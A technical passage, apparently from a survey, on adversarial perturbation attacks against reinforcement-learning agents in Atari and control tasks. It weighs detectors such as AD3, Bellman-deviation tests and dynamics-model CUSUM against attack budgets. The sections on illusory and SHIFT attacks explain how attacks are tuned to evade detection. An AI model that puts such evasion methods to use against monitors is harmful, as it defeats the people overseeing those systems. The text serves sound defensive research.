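Tekgul and Marchal tested AD3 at ε = 0.01 over ten episodes, against FGSM, their two universal perturbations and both versions of OSFW. They report recall, the detection rate per episode, and precision, the share of alarms that are correct. In Pong, both were perfect for every attack on the DQN, A2C and PPO agents. In Freeway, both were perfect in 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and agent. The exceptions were FGSM against the DQN agent, with a recall of 0.8, and the two OSFW attacks against the PPO agent, with recalls of 0.5 and 0.6.

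Attacks were harder to detect in Breakout. For the DQN agent, recall was perfect against four attacks, but precision was only 0.7. If the test used equal numbers of attacked and unattacked episodes, about 43% of the unattacked episodes were falsely flagged. Against the universal version of OSFW, precision and recall were both 0.2.

The problem in Breakout is that episodes can be short. An attacked agent can lose its last ball after as few as 112 steps, and AD3's settings for this game skip the first 60, which can leave only about 50 steps of usable evidence. A larger ε could leave even fewer, because a stronger attack ends the episode sooner. The invented example leaves out this effect, since every episode in it lasts 1,000 steps however much damage the attack does.

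These scores are encouraging but uncertain. A detector with a true detection rate of 75% would still make ten detections out of ten about 6% of the time. Tekgul and Marchal also chose the detector's settings for each game and agent to maximize a combined score for precision and recall. They describe no separate set of test episodes, so the settings may work better on those episodes than on new ones.

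How well AD3 detects an attack should depend on how many of the agent's flip thresholds ε exceeds. If ε is below all of them, a DQN agent's actions don't change, so the attack does no damage and a detector that watches only actions can do no better than chance. As ε passes more thresholds, more actions change, which increases both the damage and the evidence available to the detector.

Damage and detectability don't rise in a fixed proportion, however. Switching between Pong's two "up" buttons disturbs the action pattern without affecting the game, so AD3 could detect an attack that does no damage. In Freeway, FGSM at ε = 0.01 reduced the DQN agent's score from 34 to 0, but AD3 still missed two episodes in ten. Tekgul and Marchal attribute the low recalls to the small share of actions that the attacks changed, as low as 20–30% in some Freeway episodes.

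In theory, a test on the agent's actions can never beat the best test on its observations. The agent computes its actions from its observations, and this processing can only lower the KL divergence or leave it unchanged. AD3 is useful because nobody can write down the probability of every possible Pong screen, which the best test on the observations would require. A table of how often each of the six actions follows another has only 36 entries.

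This simplicity also has drawbacks. AD3's designers acknowledge that it assumes an attack that runs throughout the episode, and that an attacker who perturbs fewer steps may evade it. AD3 is also slow to start checking for an attack. A point in Pong takes about 100 steps, and the agent could lose around four points before the checks begin.

### The rules of the game

An altered frame can look natural on its own but make no sense after the previous one, as with the fake ball in Pong. Some detectors therefore predict the next frame or state and measure the error. Franzmeyer and colleagues used one with a learned model of the dynamics. In simulated control tasks, it flagged close to 100% of episodes under standard attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 per step.

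An attacker with no limit on ε could avoid breaking the rules by replacing the agent's whole view with a simulated game. Security researchers call this a man-in-the-middle attack. The attacker intercepts the signals between the agent and the system the agent controls, shows the agent a convincing fake, and steers the real system towards disaster. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026) works out when an agent can detect such an attack.

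Their agent has no model of the system. It has only learned value estimates $\hat Q(s,a)$, which predict the discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the agent then receives a reward $r$ and sees a next state $s'$, the Bellman deviation is

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s'),$$

where $\hat V(s')$ is the highest estimated value in the next state. The deviation compares what the agent expected with what it got plus what it now expects. Chance makes single deviations large, so the detector averages them separately for each pair of state and action, and raises an alarm if any average is too far from zero.

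Suppose that the agent's value estimates are wrong by at most $e$. Without an attack, a long average stays within $(1+\gamma)e$ of zero, because the first estimate can be off by $e$ and the discounted second one by $\gamma e$. Under attack, the fake states come from the attacker's own imperfect model of the game. Let Φ be the smallest difference that this imperfection makes to the expected result of any action in any state. The averages are then at least $\Phi - (1+\gamma)e$ from zero. The two ranges don't overlap if

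$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\,e.$$

Rani and Franceschetti prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for their detector to detect the attack without false alarms, with a probability that approaches 1 as the attack goes on. With γ = 0.99 and value estimates accurate to 0.01, the alarm threshold is about 0.02 and Φ has to exceed 0.04.

They call the condition an information advantage, because the agent has to know the system more accurately than the attacker does. If the attacker's model is perfect, Φ is zero and the guarantee disappears, in line with the KL bound. But Φ can also be zero when the model is wrong, as long as its errors don't change the expected value of an action. A test that used the full pattern of states could still catch such an attack, so this limit is due partly to the detector and only partly to the problem itself.

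An attacker who eavesdrops for longer before striking builds a better model, so the agent needs more training to detect the fake. The agent's training time grows in proportion to the attacker's eavesdropping time, and Rani and Franceschetti show that no detector can improve on that rate. They also adapt the method to attacks that start and stop, and prove that it still detects them reliably.

The proofs cover systems with finitely many states, and each average needs many visits to the same state. A Pong agent that sees four full frames would have too many states to visit each one often enough. The analysis also has no perturbation budget, because the attacker replaces the feedback entirely. In that case, detectability depends on how well the attacker can imitate the game rather than on ε.

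### The return as a clue

The damage an attack causes can also reveal it. If a Pong agent that normally wins every match 21–0 suddenly loses one 0–21, something is wrong, even if the frames look normal. A monitor can detect this from the score alone, without access to the observations or the network.

The arithmetic of the invented example also works with matches instead of steps. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, FGSM using a substitute network lowered the Pong DQN's score by about 1.5 points, and the score without an attack had a standard deviation of 1.31. If that is the spread between single matches, the attack shifted the score by 1.1 standard deviations, which a defender could detect after about eight matches at the same error rates. With full access to the DQN, FGSM shifted the score by about 31 standard deviations, which is obvious in the first match.

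However, the return is a slow signal because it falls only after the damage has happened. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that rewards in many tasks are rare or delayed, so a catastrophe may become unavoidable before it shows in the rewards. A low return may also result from a software fault or a change in the game rather than an attack.

In Pong, an attacker who wants to ruin the score cannot also preserve it. That is possible when the harm and the return are different things. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents pursue a shared reward while trying to keep a separate safety cost below a limit. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who alters the observations of some of the agents in order to raise the safety cost. They define the attack as stealthy if the team's reward falls by no more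 than a tolerance τ:

$$\max_\delta \; J_C^{\text{attacked}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta_t^i\| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; J_R^{\text{attacked}} \ge J_R - \tau.$$

$J_C$ is the expected safety cost, $J_R$ is the expected reward, and $\delta_t^i$ is the perturbation that agent $i$ receives at step $t$. The attacker must limit both the size of each perturbation and the reward the team loses. The attacker first chooses the actions that the compromised agents should take, allowing for the other agents' attempts to compensate, and then looks for perturbations within ε that produce those actions.

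Zhu and colleagues report that their attack caused much higher safety costs than earlier attacks while preserving the task reward. This is plausible because safety rules often limit the reward. For example, a delivery robot arrives sooner if it ignores the speed limit. Zhu and colleagues also cite work on single agents in which an attack raised both reward and safety cost.

This definition of stealth covers only monitors that look for a drop in reward. A defender who tracked the safety cost would see the attack at once, and a detector that examines frames or actions might also catch it. An attack that makes the reward suspiciously *high* still counts as stealthy.

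The same study proves an upper bound on the increase in safety cost that is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain more by compromising more agents than by enlarging each perturbation. If so, a detector that catches large perturbations may push attackers towards small perturbations of many agents. But the actual damage need not grow as the bound does, and each additional compromised agent gives a defender another place to detect the attack.

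### Equal budgets, unequal detectability

The budget is a cap, and attacks differ in how much of it they use. FGSM moves every value it changes by the full ε, while Tekgul and Marchal's universal perturbations move many values by less than ε or not at all. In their comparison at ε = 0.01, the universal perturbations were visibly smaller than FGSM's, and UAP-S's was the smallest in Pong. Tekgul and Marchal conclude that universal perturbations are probably harder to detect by size, though they didn't test this with a detector that examines frames.

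A perturbation that changes only a quarter of the values by ε has the same ℓ∞ size as an FGSM perturbation but half the ℓ2 size. In a test where evidence grows with the square of the ℓ2 size, each frame would provide a quarter as much evidence as it would under FGSM.

A universal perturbation is the same in every frame, so averaging many frames can reveal it. Suppose a fixed camera has noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel, which easily hides a change of 0.01 in one frame. Averaging 1,000 frames of an unchanging background reduces the noise to about 0.0006, which makes the change clearly visible. FGSM recomputes its signs for each observation, so averaging would cancel at least part of its perturbation. Over a long match, a universal perturbation might therefore be easier to detect than a larger FGSM perturbation.

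In Freeway, AD3 detected attacks with the same ε at different rates. All five attacks on the PPO agent used ε = 0.01, and AD3 caught every episode under FGSM and the universal perturbations but only half of those under OSFW. The ranking of attacks by detectability also changes with the detector. FGSM was the easiest attack to detect from single frames in Pong, but it was the only attack on the DQN agent in Freeway that AD3 sometimes missed.

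Even the actual size of a perturbation does not reliably predict whether it will be detected. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, AdvRL-GAN's perturbations were large but natural-looking, and in Pong both frame detectors caught them less often than FGSM's. A detector trained on natural pictures responds to how unnatural a frame looks, which depends only partly on the perturbation's size.

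The effect of the budget ε on detection is clearest when a researcher fixes the attack, the detector and the false alarm rate and varies only ε. None of these studies does this across a full range of budgets. Franzmeyer and colleagues used two budgets in their control tasks, 0.05 and 0.2. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives one set of detection rates per attack. Tekgul and Marchal varied ε finely when they measured damage, but they report AD3's precision and recall only at 0.01. They also tested AD3 at 0.02 in Pong, where it again raised the alarm before the end of every attacked game.

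Both of those budgets are well into the range where the undefended agent loses nearly every point, so AD3 had many flipped actions from which to detect the attack. UAP-S halves the return even at ε = 0.004. AD3 would presumably miss more attacks at that budget because fewer actions are flipped in each episode, but Tekgul and Marchal don't report how many.

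## Net damage when detected attacks are stopped

A larger budget raises the damage an attack does and also the chance that a detector catches it. If the defender stops every attack the detector catches, only the attacks that escape still count. *Net damage* is what remains:

$$N(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)\,\big(1 - p(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $D$ is the damage with no defender, as a share of the largest possible loss of return, and $p$ is the detection rate per episode. In Pong the largest possible loss is 42 points, from +21 to −21, so an attack that lowers a perfect agent's score to 0 has $D = 0.5$.

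This example uses the invented monitor from before, with its 1,000-step episodes and 3% false alarm rate. Its four relative budgets now correspond to ε = 0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008. The damage figures below are also invented, but they follow the usual pattern, in which damage rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off as the budget grows.

| ε | Damage | Detection rate | Net damage if detection prevents all of it | If it prevents 60% | If it prevents 30% |
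|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 0.004 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 0.008 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With a perfect response to detection, net damage peaks at a perturbation budget of 0.002. An attack at 0.001 usually goes undetected but does little damage. An attack at 0.004 nearly ruins the agent's score, but only in the one episode in ten where the monitor misses it.

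Multiplying average damage by the fraction of episodes that escape detection is accurate only if the attack does as much damage, on average, in those episodes as in the ones the detector catches. The product probably overstates net damage, because episodes with many flipped actions tend to be both more damaging and easier to detect. It is safer to score each episode separately, count its damage as zero if the detector flagged it, and average the results.

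### How the response moves the peak

Stopping an attack rarely undoes all of its damage. Let ρ (rho) be the share that detection prevents. Then

$$N(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)\,\big(1 - \rho\,p(\varepsilon)\big).$$

A late alarm and a weak response both lower ρ. If half the damage is already done when the alarm goes off, ρ is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the alarm is instant but the agent switches to a backup controller that recovers only half of the lost return. If nobody monitors the agent, ρ is zero and the net damage equals the full damage, so the attacker has no reason to use less than the largest budget.

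In the invented example, the best of the four budgets moves from 0.002 to 0.004 once ρ drops below about 0.65, and to 0.008 once it drops below about 0.53. So the detector can be excellent and the attacker can still do best with a large perturbation, if the response is mediocre. (Using one ρ for every budget is a simplification. Large perturbations trip a running-total detector like CUSUM sooner, so less of their damage comes before the alarm, and this pulls the peak back towards smaller budgets.)

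The peak can also move toward smaller budgets. If the attacker loses more from being caught than it gains from the damage, ρ is effectively above 1, and once ρ exceeds about 2, the smallest budget in the table is the best for the attacker. Longer episodes have a similar effect because they give the monitor more evidence. Over 4,000 steps instead of 1,000, the detection rates at budgets of 0.001 and 0.002 rise to 0.38 and 0.90. With a perfect response, the net damage is then 0.09 at 0.001 and 0.05 at 0.002, so the peak is lower and occurs at a smaller budget.

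AD3, the action-sequence detector, can take 600 steps to raise an alarm in Pong. With an alarm that late, a badly attacked agent may already have lost around six points. If the match could then continue without the attacker, the agent could still win 21–6, which would put ρ at about 0.86.

Tekgul and Marchal tested the simplest response, suspending the match when AD3 raises the alarm. They counted a loss only if the computer reached 21 points before the alarm. The undefended Pong agent lost all ten games under each of five attacks at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and with AD3 it lost none. The robustly trained agent, without a detector, also lost none at 0.01, but at 0.02 it lost nine of ten games under FGSM and all ten under the other attacks.

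By that measure AD3 reduces net damage to zero. But under it an abandoned match counts as no worse than a win, and the points already lost don't count at all. The measure would suit a task where only avoiding disaster matters. If the agent has a job to finish, every suspension does some harm that the net damage formula leaves out, including suspensions caused by false alarms.

### Why very large budgets fail

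Increasing the perturbation can keep adding evidence of an attack after the damage has reached its maximum. The undefended DQN in Pong already loses 21–0, the worst possible score, under FGSM at ε = 0.01. Raising ε to 0.05 can't lower the score further, but if evidence grows with the square of the perturbation, as in the invented example, the defender gets 25 times as much evidence at each step.

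Large budgets can also fail without anyone raising an alarm. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a Freeway agent protected by DP-DQN, which cleans each observation with a diffusion model and then follows a deliberately cautious policy. They tried three attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of one grey level and again at fifteen. MinBest pushes down the network's output for its preferred action. (An SSIM of 1 means that the altered frame is identical to the original.)

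| Attack | Return at 1/255 | Return at 15/255 | Actions changed at 1/255 | Actions changed at 15/255 | SSIM at 1/255 | SSIM at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 30.0 | 29.0 | 3.5% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| MinBest | 30.2 | 29.4 | 3.7% | 7.3% | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| PA-AD | 30.8 | 29.0 | 6.5% | 10.3% | 1.00 | 0.59 |

Raising the budget fifteenfold lowered the agent's score by at most one to two more crossings, and some of that difference is random variation, since scores varied by about one crossing between runs. The same increase turned the frames from nearly perfect copies into obviously damaged ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues explain that this kind of noise rarely changes what the picture shows. Noise of fifteen grey levels leaves the cars in the same places, so a model that has learned what Freeway looks like can restore the frame.

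Even without a defence, visible distortion doesn't guarantee damage. Wang and colleagues gave every attack on their world-model agent the same budget of 24/255. In Pong, the universal perturbation distorted the frames most, with an SSIM of 0.34, yet the agent still won by 18 points. The MAD attack, which tries to shift the agent's action probabilities as far as possible, distorted the frames less, with an SSIM of 0.86, but cut the winning margin to 7.

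One-step attacks can also fail at large budgets because FGSM moves the full ε in one step, even if the slope changes on the way. In the earlier Pong example, the lead of "up" over "down" has fallen to −0.05 at ε = 0.005. If another part of the network becomes active beyond this point and the lead then grows by 20 per unit of ε, it is back to zero at ε = 0.0075, and at 0.01 the agent makes the right move again. PGD takes smaller steps, so it could stop before the lead recovers.

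This is sound in principle, but the published scores don't show it clearly. The undefended Pong agent's score recovered by about a point at most when FGSM's budget grew beyond 0.01, and scores vary by at least that much between games. Saturation is by far the better-supported explanation.

### A frame-prediction defence in Pong and Freeway

If detection makes a large budget a disadvantage for the attacker, the agent's return under attack should rise at some point as ε grows. Tekgul and Marchal's tests of the Visual Foresight defence come close to showing this.

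The Visual Foresight defence predicts the current frame from the previous three frames and the agent's actions. It then compares the agent's estimates for two actions, the one the agent would prefer on the predicted frame and the one it chose on the frame it received. If the estimate for the chosen action is lower by more than a threshold, the defence treats the frame as attacked and plays the action preferred on the predicted frame, so the game continues.

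Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt the defence for their own DQN agents and set the threshold to the value that gave the best detection and recovery. The table shows average returns over ten episodes with the defence in place.

| Attack | Pong, ε = 0.01 | Pong, 0.02 | Pong, 0.05 | Freeway, ε = 0.01 | Freeway, 0.02 | Freeway, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
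| FGSM | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | 0.7 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 22.9 | 24.0 | 29.0 |
| UAP-O | 0.4 | 5.3 | −14.1 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| OSFW | −19.7 | −19.7 | −20.0 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OSFW, universal version | −21.0 | −20.5 | −21.0 | 20.9 | 4.4 | 0.0 |

The UAP-S results fit the net-damage argument. In Pong, doubling the budget from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the agent's loss from 20.3 points to 11.6, presumably because the defence detected the larger perturbation more often. The later drop in the agent's score from 9.4 to 7.6 means little, since scores at a budget of 0.05 had a standard deviation of 4.7. In Freeway, the agent's return under UAP-S rose with each increase in the budget.

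The other rows fit the prediction much less well. UAP-O in Pong followed it up to 0.02 and then did far more damage at 0.05. Both versions of OSFW beat the defence in Pong at every budget, and in Freeway they became much more damaging as ε grew. FGSM failed at every budget, even the smallest.

A likely reason is that Visual Foresight makes its predictions from frames the attacker has already altered. FGSM computes a new perturbation for each observation, so the current one can't be predicted from the last few frames, and the predicted frame is roughly clean. A universal perturbation or an OSFW pattern is already in all the earlier frames. The predictor may carry it over into the predicted frame, so the defence either detects no difference or falls back on an action that is just as bad. A larger ε corrupts the predictor's input more, which would explain why UAP-O recovers at ε = 0.05. Tekgul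 and Marchal say only that the defence depends on the accuracy of its predictions and on the threshold.

These results support the claim only in part. A larger budget can do less net damage against a defence that detects it, but only if the perturbation doesn't also disable the defence. The test starts at ε = 0.01, where the undefended agent has already lost everything, so it can't show net damage rising towards a peak. Tekgul and Marchal don't report how often the defence detected each attack, so better detection can't be separated from better recovery.

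At ε = 0.01, the average margin under UAP-S was 0.7, but a separate table in the same paper lists no losses in the agent's ten games. A Pong match to 21 can't end in a draw, so ten wins would give an average margin of at least 1. The two figures may come from different sets of games.

### Detection-adjusted scores in four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues measured something very close to net damage directly. Their tasks aren't games in the Atari sense but four standard exercises in simulated control:

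- CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by moving the cart beneath it
- Pendulum, where it applies torque to hold a pendulum upright
- Hopper, where it makes a one-legged body travel to the right
- HalfCheetah, where it does the same with a running body

Each agent receives at most 17 measurements per step and no images. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained the agents with PPO, froze them, and tested each attack on 200 episodes for each of five random seeds. The per-step ℓ2 budgets were 0.05 and 0.2, on observations scaled so that the largest value is 1.

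The researchers' detector combined their learned dynamics model with a CUSUM alarm, at a false alarm rate of 3% per episode. The attacker scored zero for any episode the detector flagged. The researchers describe this as a middle ground, since a real defender could do anything from nothing to tracking down the attacker.

One of the standard attacks they tested is a learned adversary, trained by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return. The appendix lists its returns and detection rates at both budgets. Multiplying the loss of return by the share of undetected episodes, and dividing by the largest loss that any attack caused in that task, gives the net damage:

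| Task | Return without attack | Return at 0.05 | Detection rate | Net damage | Return at 0.2 | Detection rate | Net damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9.4 | 80.5% | 0.20 | 9.3 | 100% | 0 |
| Pendulum | −189 | −797 | 76.3% | 0.12 | −1,387 | 100% | 0 |
| Hopper | 958 | 144 | 87.4% | 0.06 | −762 | 95.6% | 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,571 | 100% | 0 | −1,644 | 100% | 0 |

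The larger budget did more damage in every task, though the difference is negligible in CartPole because the pole falls almost at once at either budget. But net damage fell in three tasks and was already zero at the smaller budget in the fourth. This is the best direct evidence that increasing the budget can reduce net damage. Even the smaller budget was well above the one that maximizes net damage, since the detector caught at least three quarters of the attacks. Finding that maximum would require tests at budgets below 0.05.

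The other standard attack, from Kumar and colleagues, needs a discrete set of actions, so it could be run only in CartPole. A budget of 0.05 was evidently too small to do much damage, since the agent kept 485 of its 500 points, but it was still large enough for the detector to catch the attack 87% of the time.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested whether a defender could do without a detector by making the agent more robust. They tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the observations so that the agent learns not to depend on small differences, and adversarial pretraining with ATLA. They report average improvements of 61% for smoothing and 10% for pretraining at a budget of 0.05, but only 15% and 8% at 0.2.

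The 61% looks like a mistake. The other three figures match the drops in the learned adversary's score in the paper's table, but for smoothing at 0.05 the table shows that score falling from 85% to 50%, a drop of 35 points. The table's only 61-point difference is a change for the worse, since the score of Kumar and colleagues' attack rose from 3% to 64% with smoothing. The conclusion still holds with 35 in place of 61, at least for the learned adversary. Toughening helps less against large perturbations, and those are the ones a detector catches.

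The last part of the study tested whether people could spot the attacks. Ten graduate-level students, who didn't know what the study was about, watched an ordinary introductory video of CartPole and of Pendulum. They then watched 42 short clips and judged whether each showed the same system as the introduction. All attacks used a budget of 0.2. Franzmeyer and colleagues designed the "illusory" attack in the last row to be hard to detect.

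| Clips | Share judged suspicious, Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.5% | 37.0% |
| Learned adversary | 96.3% | 66.7% |
| Kumar and colleagues' attack | not possible | 83.3% |
| Illusory attack | 37.0% | 27.7% |

People were suspicious of a third of the ordinary clips, a high false-alarm rate by the detector's standard. They were suspicious of the standard attacks far more often, but couldn't tell the illusory attack from normal behaviour.

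Ten people is a very small sample, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. (All the percentages are multiples of 1/54, which fits nine people judging six clips of each kind better than it fits ten.) Overall, the viewers judged 34% of unattacked clips and 32% of illusory ones suspicious, but so few answers could easily miss a true difference of ten percentage points. The study shows that the illusory attack is much harder to see than the others, but not that people can't see it, especially if they watch for longer.

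### Limiting detectability instead of size

The illusory attack is a counterexample to the idea that a large perturbation has to be conspicuous. Its main constraint is on how far the attack changes the statistics of what the agent sees:

$$\min \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{KL}\big(P_0 \,\|\, P_1\big) \le \kappa.$$

$P_0$ now describes whole episodes of observations and actions without an attack, and $P_1$ describes whole episodes with one. The limit on the divergence between them is κ (kappa), written ε in the paper. At κ = 0, the attack cannot be detected from the agent's observations and actions.

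Franzmeyer and colleagues explain the principle with a game that lasts one step. It starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks one of two actions. Rewards of 2 for the right action in A, 1/2 for the right action in B, and nothing for a wrong one reproduce the returns in the paper. Without an attack, the expected return is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 1.$$

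An attacker who doesn't care about detection always shows the agent the wrong state, and the return drops to 0. But the agent now sees A in two thirds of the games instead of one third, which reveals the attack over many games.

To stay hidden, the attacker has to show A in one third of games. It can always show B when the true state is A if it shows A in half of the games that start in B. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 · 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The agent earns a reward only when the true state is B and the attacker shows B, so its expected return is 2/3 · 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/6. The attacker gives up a sixth of the possible damage to become undetectable.

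In between, the attacker can trade one for the other by lying more often when the true state is B:

| How often the attacker shows A when the state is B | How often the agent sees A | Expected return | KL divergence per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0.06 |
| always | 2/3 | 0 | 0.23 |

Going halfway from 1/6 to 0 takes only about a quarter of the divergence needed to go all the way. Extra damage therefore adds little detectability at first and much more towards the end. When Franzmeyer and colleagues solved this game numerically, the damage likewise grew as they relaxed the limit, until it matched that of the unconstrained attack.

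In the four control tasks they tested two kinds of illusory attack. One is learned and has a limit on divergence as well as the same size budgets as before. The other is designed to be undetectable and has a size budget of 1, twenty times the smallest. It relies on the symmetry of the starting positions in these tasks. The agent sees a mirror image of the true starting position, followed by what would happen from there. Its actions go to a system in a different state, so every observation is false, but together the observations form an ordinary episode.

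These are the detection rates and the net damage, calculated as before:

| Task | Learned, budget 0.05 | Learned, budget 0.2 | Mirror image, budget 1 | Flagged with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.5%, 0.98 | 3.7%, 0.96 | 3.1%, 0.93 | 3.2% |
| Pendulum | 0%, 0.28 | 3.6%, 0.64 | 3.0%, 0.82 | 3.2% |
| Hopper | 0%, 0.44 | 1.6%, 0.70 | 3.1%, 0.16 | 2.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 0%, 0.65 | 0%, 0.67 | 2.9%, 0.59 | 3.1% |

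For the learned illusory attack, a larger budget raised net damage in three tasks and made little difference in CartPole, where 0.05 was already enough. The standard adversary showed the opposite pattern. The drop in net damage at larger budgets is therefore a property of attacks that ignore detection. An attacker who controls detectability directly can use a larger size budget to do more net damage.

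The mirror-image attack set off the detector about as often as no attack did, as the theory requires. Its damage varied a lot, probably because it makes the agent's actions irrelevant to the true state without selecting harmful ones. In Hopper, it reduced the agent's score from 958 to 679.

The zeros in the table are suspiciously low. Normal episodes trigger the alarm about 3% of the time, so roughly 30 of the 1,000 attacked episodes should have done so by chance. None did, so the attacked episodes must look more regular than normal ones. A defender could suspect an attack because the usual false alarms had stopped, but noticing this would take many episodes. Franzmeyer and colleagues also adjusted the attack's divergence limit to this detector's sensitivity in each task. They could only estimate the divergence in tasks this large, so the low detection rates show only that the attack evades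 this detector, and a different one might do better.

The attacker also needs to know and control a great deal:

- It sees the true state of the system and everything the agent has seen and done.
- It knows how the system responds to each action. In these experiments it used the simulator's own physics engine, so its model was perfect.
- It can sample the agent's behaviour in advance.
- The agent has no other source of information. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that even its sense of reward depends on the observations, so the attacker can falsify that as well.

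The mirror-image version also has to control the agent's input from the very first observation. These assumptions are much stronger than assuming the attacker has the network's weights. The perfect model matters most because, under Rani and Franceschetti's condition, a defender who knows the system better than the attacker does can find errors in the fake observations. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough and recommend securing the hardware and the channels that carry the observations.

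Nobody has shown that this exact approach works on video games, and Sun, Liu and colleagues write that it doesn't scale to images. Wang and colleagues included an "Illusory" attack among their baselines, and it lowered the Pong agent's return from 21 to 16. But they class it with the attacks that treat each frame separately, whereas the original limits the statistics of the whole episode. Their version's perturbations flickered strongly and gave an SSIM of 0.60, so the result is weak evidence about an attack that is hard to detect.

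For images, Sun, Liu and colleagues replaced the limit on perturbation size with a requirement that the false frame be plausible. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model that has learned what normally follows a given stretch of play, and steers it towards frames that will make the agent choose badly. One version, SHIFT-O, stays close to the true game but changes something important. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians from a crossing. The other, SHIFT-I, shows the agent a self-consistent imaginary game that drifts away from the real one.

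In Freeway, fifteen grey levels of noise had almost no effect on the DP-DQN defence, but SHIFT-O lowered the return to 21.8 and SHIFT-I lowered it to 10.6. Their frames had SSIM scores of 0.999 and 0.990, respectively. Removing an object changes a few pixels by a lot, so the perturbation can be very large in ℓ∞ while the frame as a whole stays almost the same.

Realism was also measured with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds frames and makes larger errors on those unlike its training data. SHIFT's errors were about 1.0, compared with 3.5 for PGD at a budget of one grey level and 4.4 at fifteen. This comparison favours SHIFT because the attack uses the same kind of autoencoder, trained on clean frames, to correct its own pictures. The distance between consecutive frames is a fairer test, and on that measure SHIFT scored about the same as the one-grey-level attacks.

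A defender can still exploit a weakness in each version. A detector that remembers the previous frame could notice when SHIFT-O makes an object vanish between frames. SHIFT-I avoids such jumps, but it has to keep its imaginary game going even at steps where it isn't steering the agent, and a single true frame from a second camera would expose it.

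## How budgets are chosen and reported in robustness tests

Damage and detectability can both change steeply with the perturbation budget ε, so testing at a single budget means that the choice of ε determines much of the result. Many researchers take the value from an earlier paper. Others raise ε until the agent's score collapses, look for a perturbation that still looks harmless to a person, or tune the attack to a particular detector's sensitivity.

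### Inherited values

For Atari, the usual value is one grey level, an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2020, and Li and colleagues still trained at it in 2025. In simulated control, where the observation is a list of measurements, Zhang and colleagues set a separate ℓ∞ budget for each task. These are the values, with the undefended agent's return under the strongest of five attacks:

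| Task | Agent | ε | Return without attack | Return under strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 0.05 | 4,620 | 914 |
| Humanoid | PPO | 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 |
| Ant | DDPG | 0.2 | 1,487 | 142 |
| Inverted Pendulum | DDPG | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 |
| Reacher | DDPG | 1.5 | −4.4 | −27.9 |

DDPG is a training algorithm for continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint. The budgets apply to normalized measurements. If normalizing means dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, as is common, the Hopper attacker can shift a reading by 0.075 standard deviations and the Reacher attacker by 1.5. A robot's owner would want to know whether a real sensor could be that wrong, and can't learn this from a budget set by convention.

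Researchers can compare defences across papers when the papers use the same budget. Sun and colleagues kept 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for the walker but tested Ant at 0.15, so their Ant scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

The conventional Atari budget of 1/255 can also be too large for comparing attacks on undefended agents and too small for testing robustly trained ones. An undefended Pong agent already scores −21, the minimum, at 1/255, so two strong attacks will tie there however different they are. To separate such attacks, Sun and colleagues used a budget of 0.0002 for a Pong DQN, a twentieth of a grey level. For Seaquest, they used 0.0005 against a DQN and 0.005 against an A2C agent. Choosing a budget for each game and agent keeps scores above the minimum, but it also lets researchers pick the value at which their own method looks best. Sun and colleagues do report other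 budgets in an appendix. For robustly trained agents, 1/255 can be too small to reveal a weakness, as with the Pong agent that lost nothing at 0.01 and nearly everything at 0.02.

### Sweeping until the score collapses

A sweep like the one Huang and colleagues ran shows where the return starts to fall and how fast. Its weakness is that it measures the attack as much as the agent. Sun and colleagues' results for the Pong DQN at ε = 0.0002 make this plain:

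| Attack | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Random noise | 21 |
| SA-RL | 20 |
| MaxDiff | 15 |
| MinQ | 14 |
| MinBest | −10 |
| MinBest with momentum | −14 |
| PA-AD | −21 |

MinQ steers the agent towards the action it values least, and MaxDiff shifts its action probabilities as far as possible. A tester who swept ε with either attack would conclude that the agent collapses at a budget well above 0.0002, but under PA-AD it has already collapsed at 0.0002.

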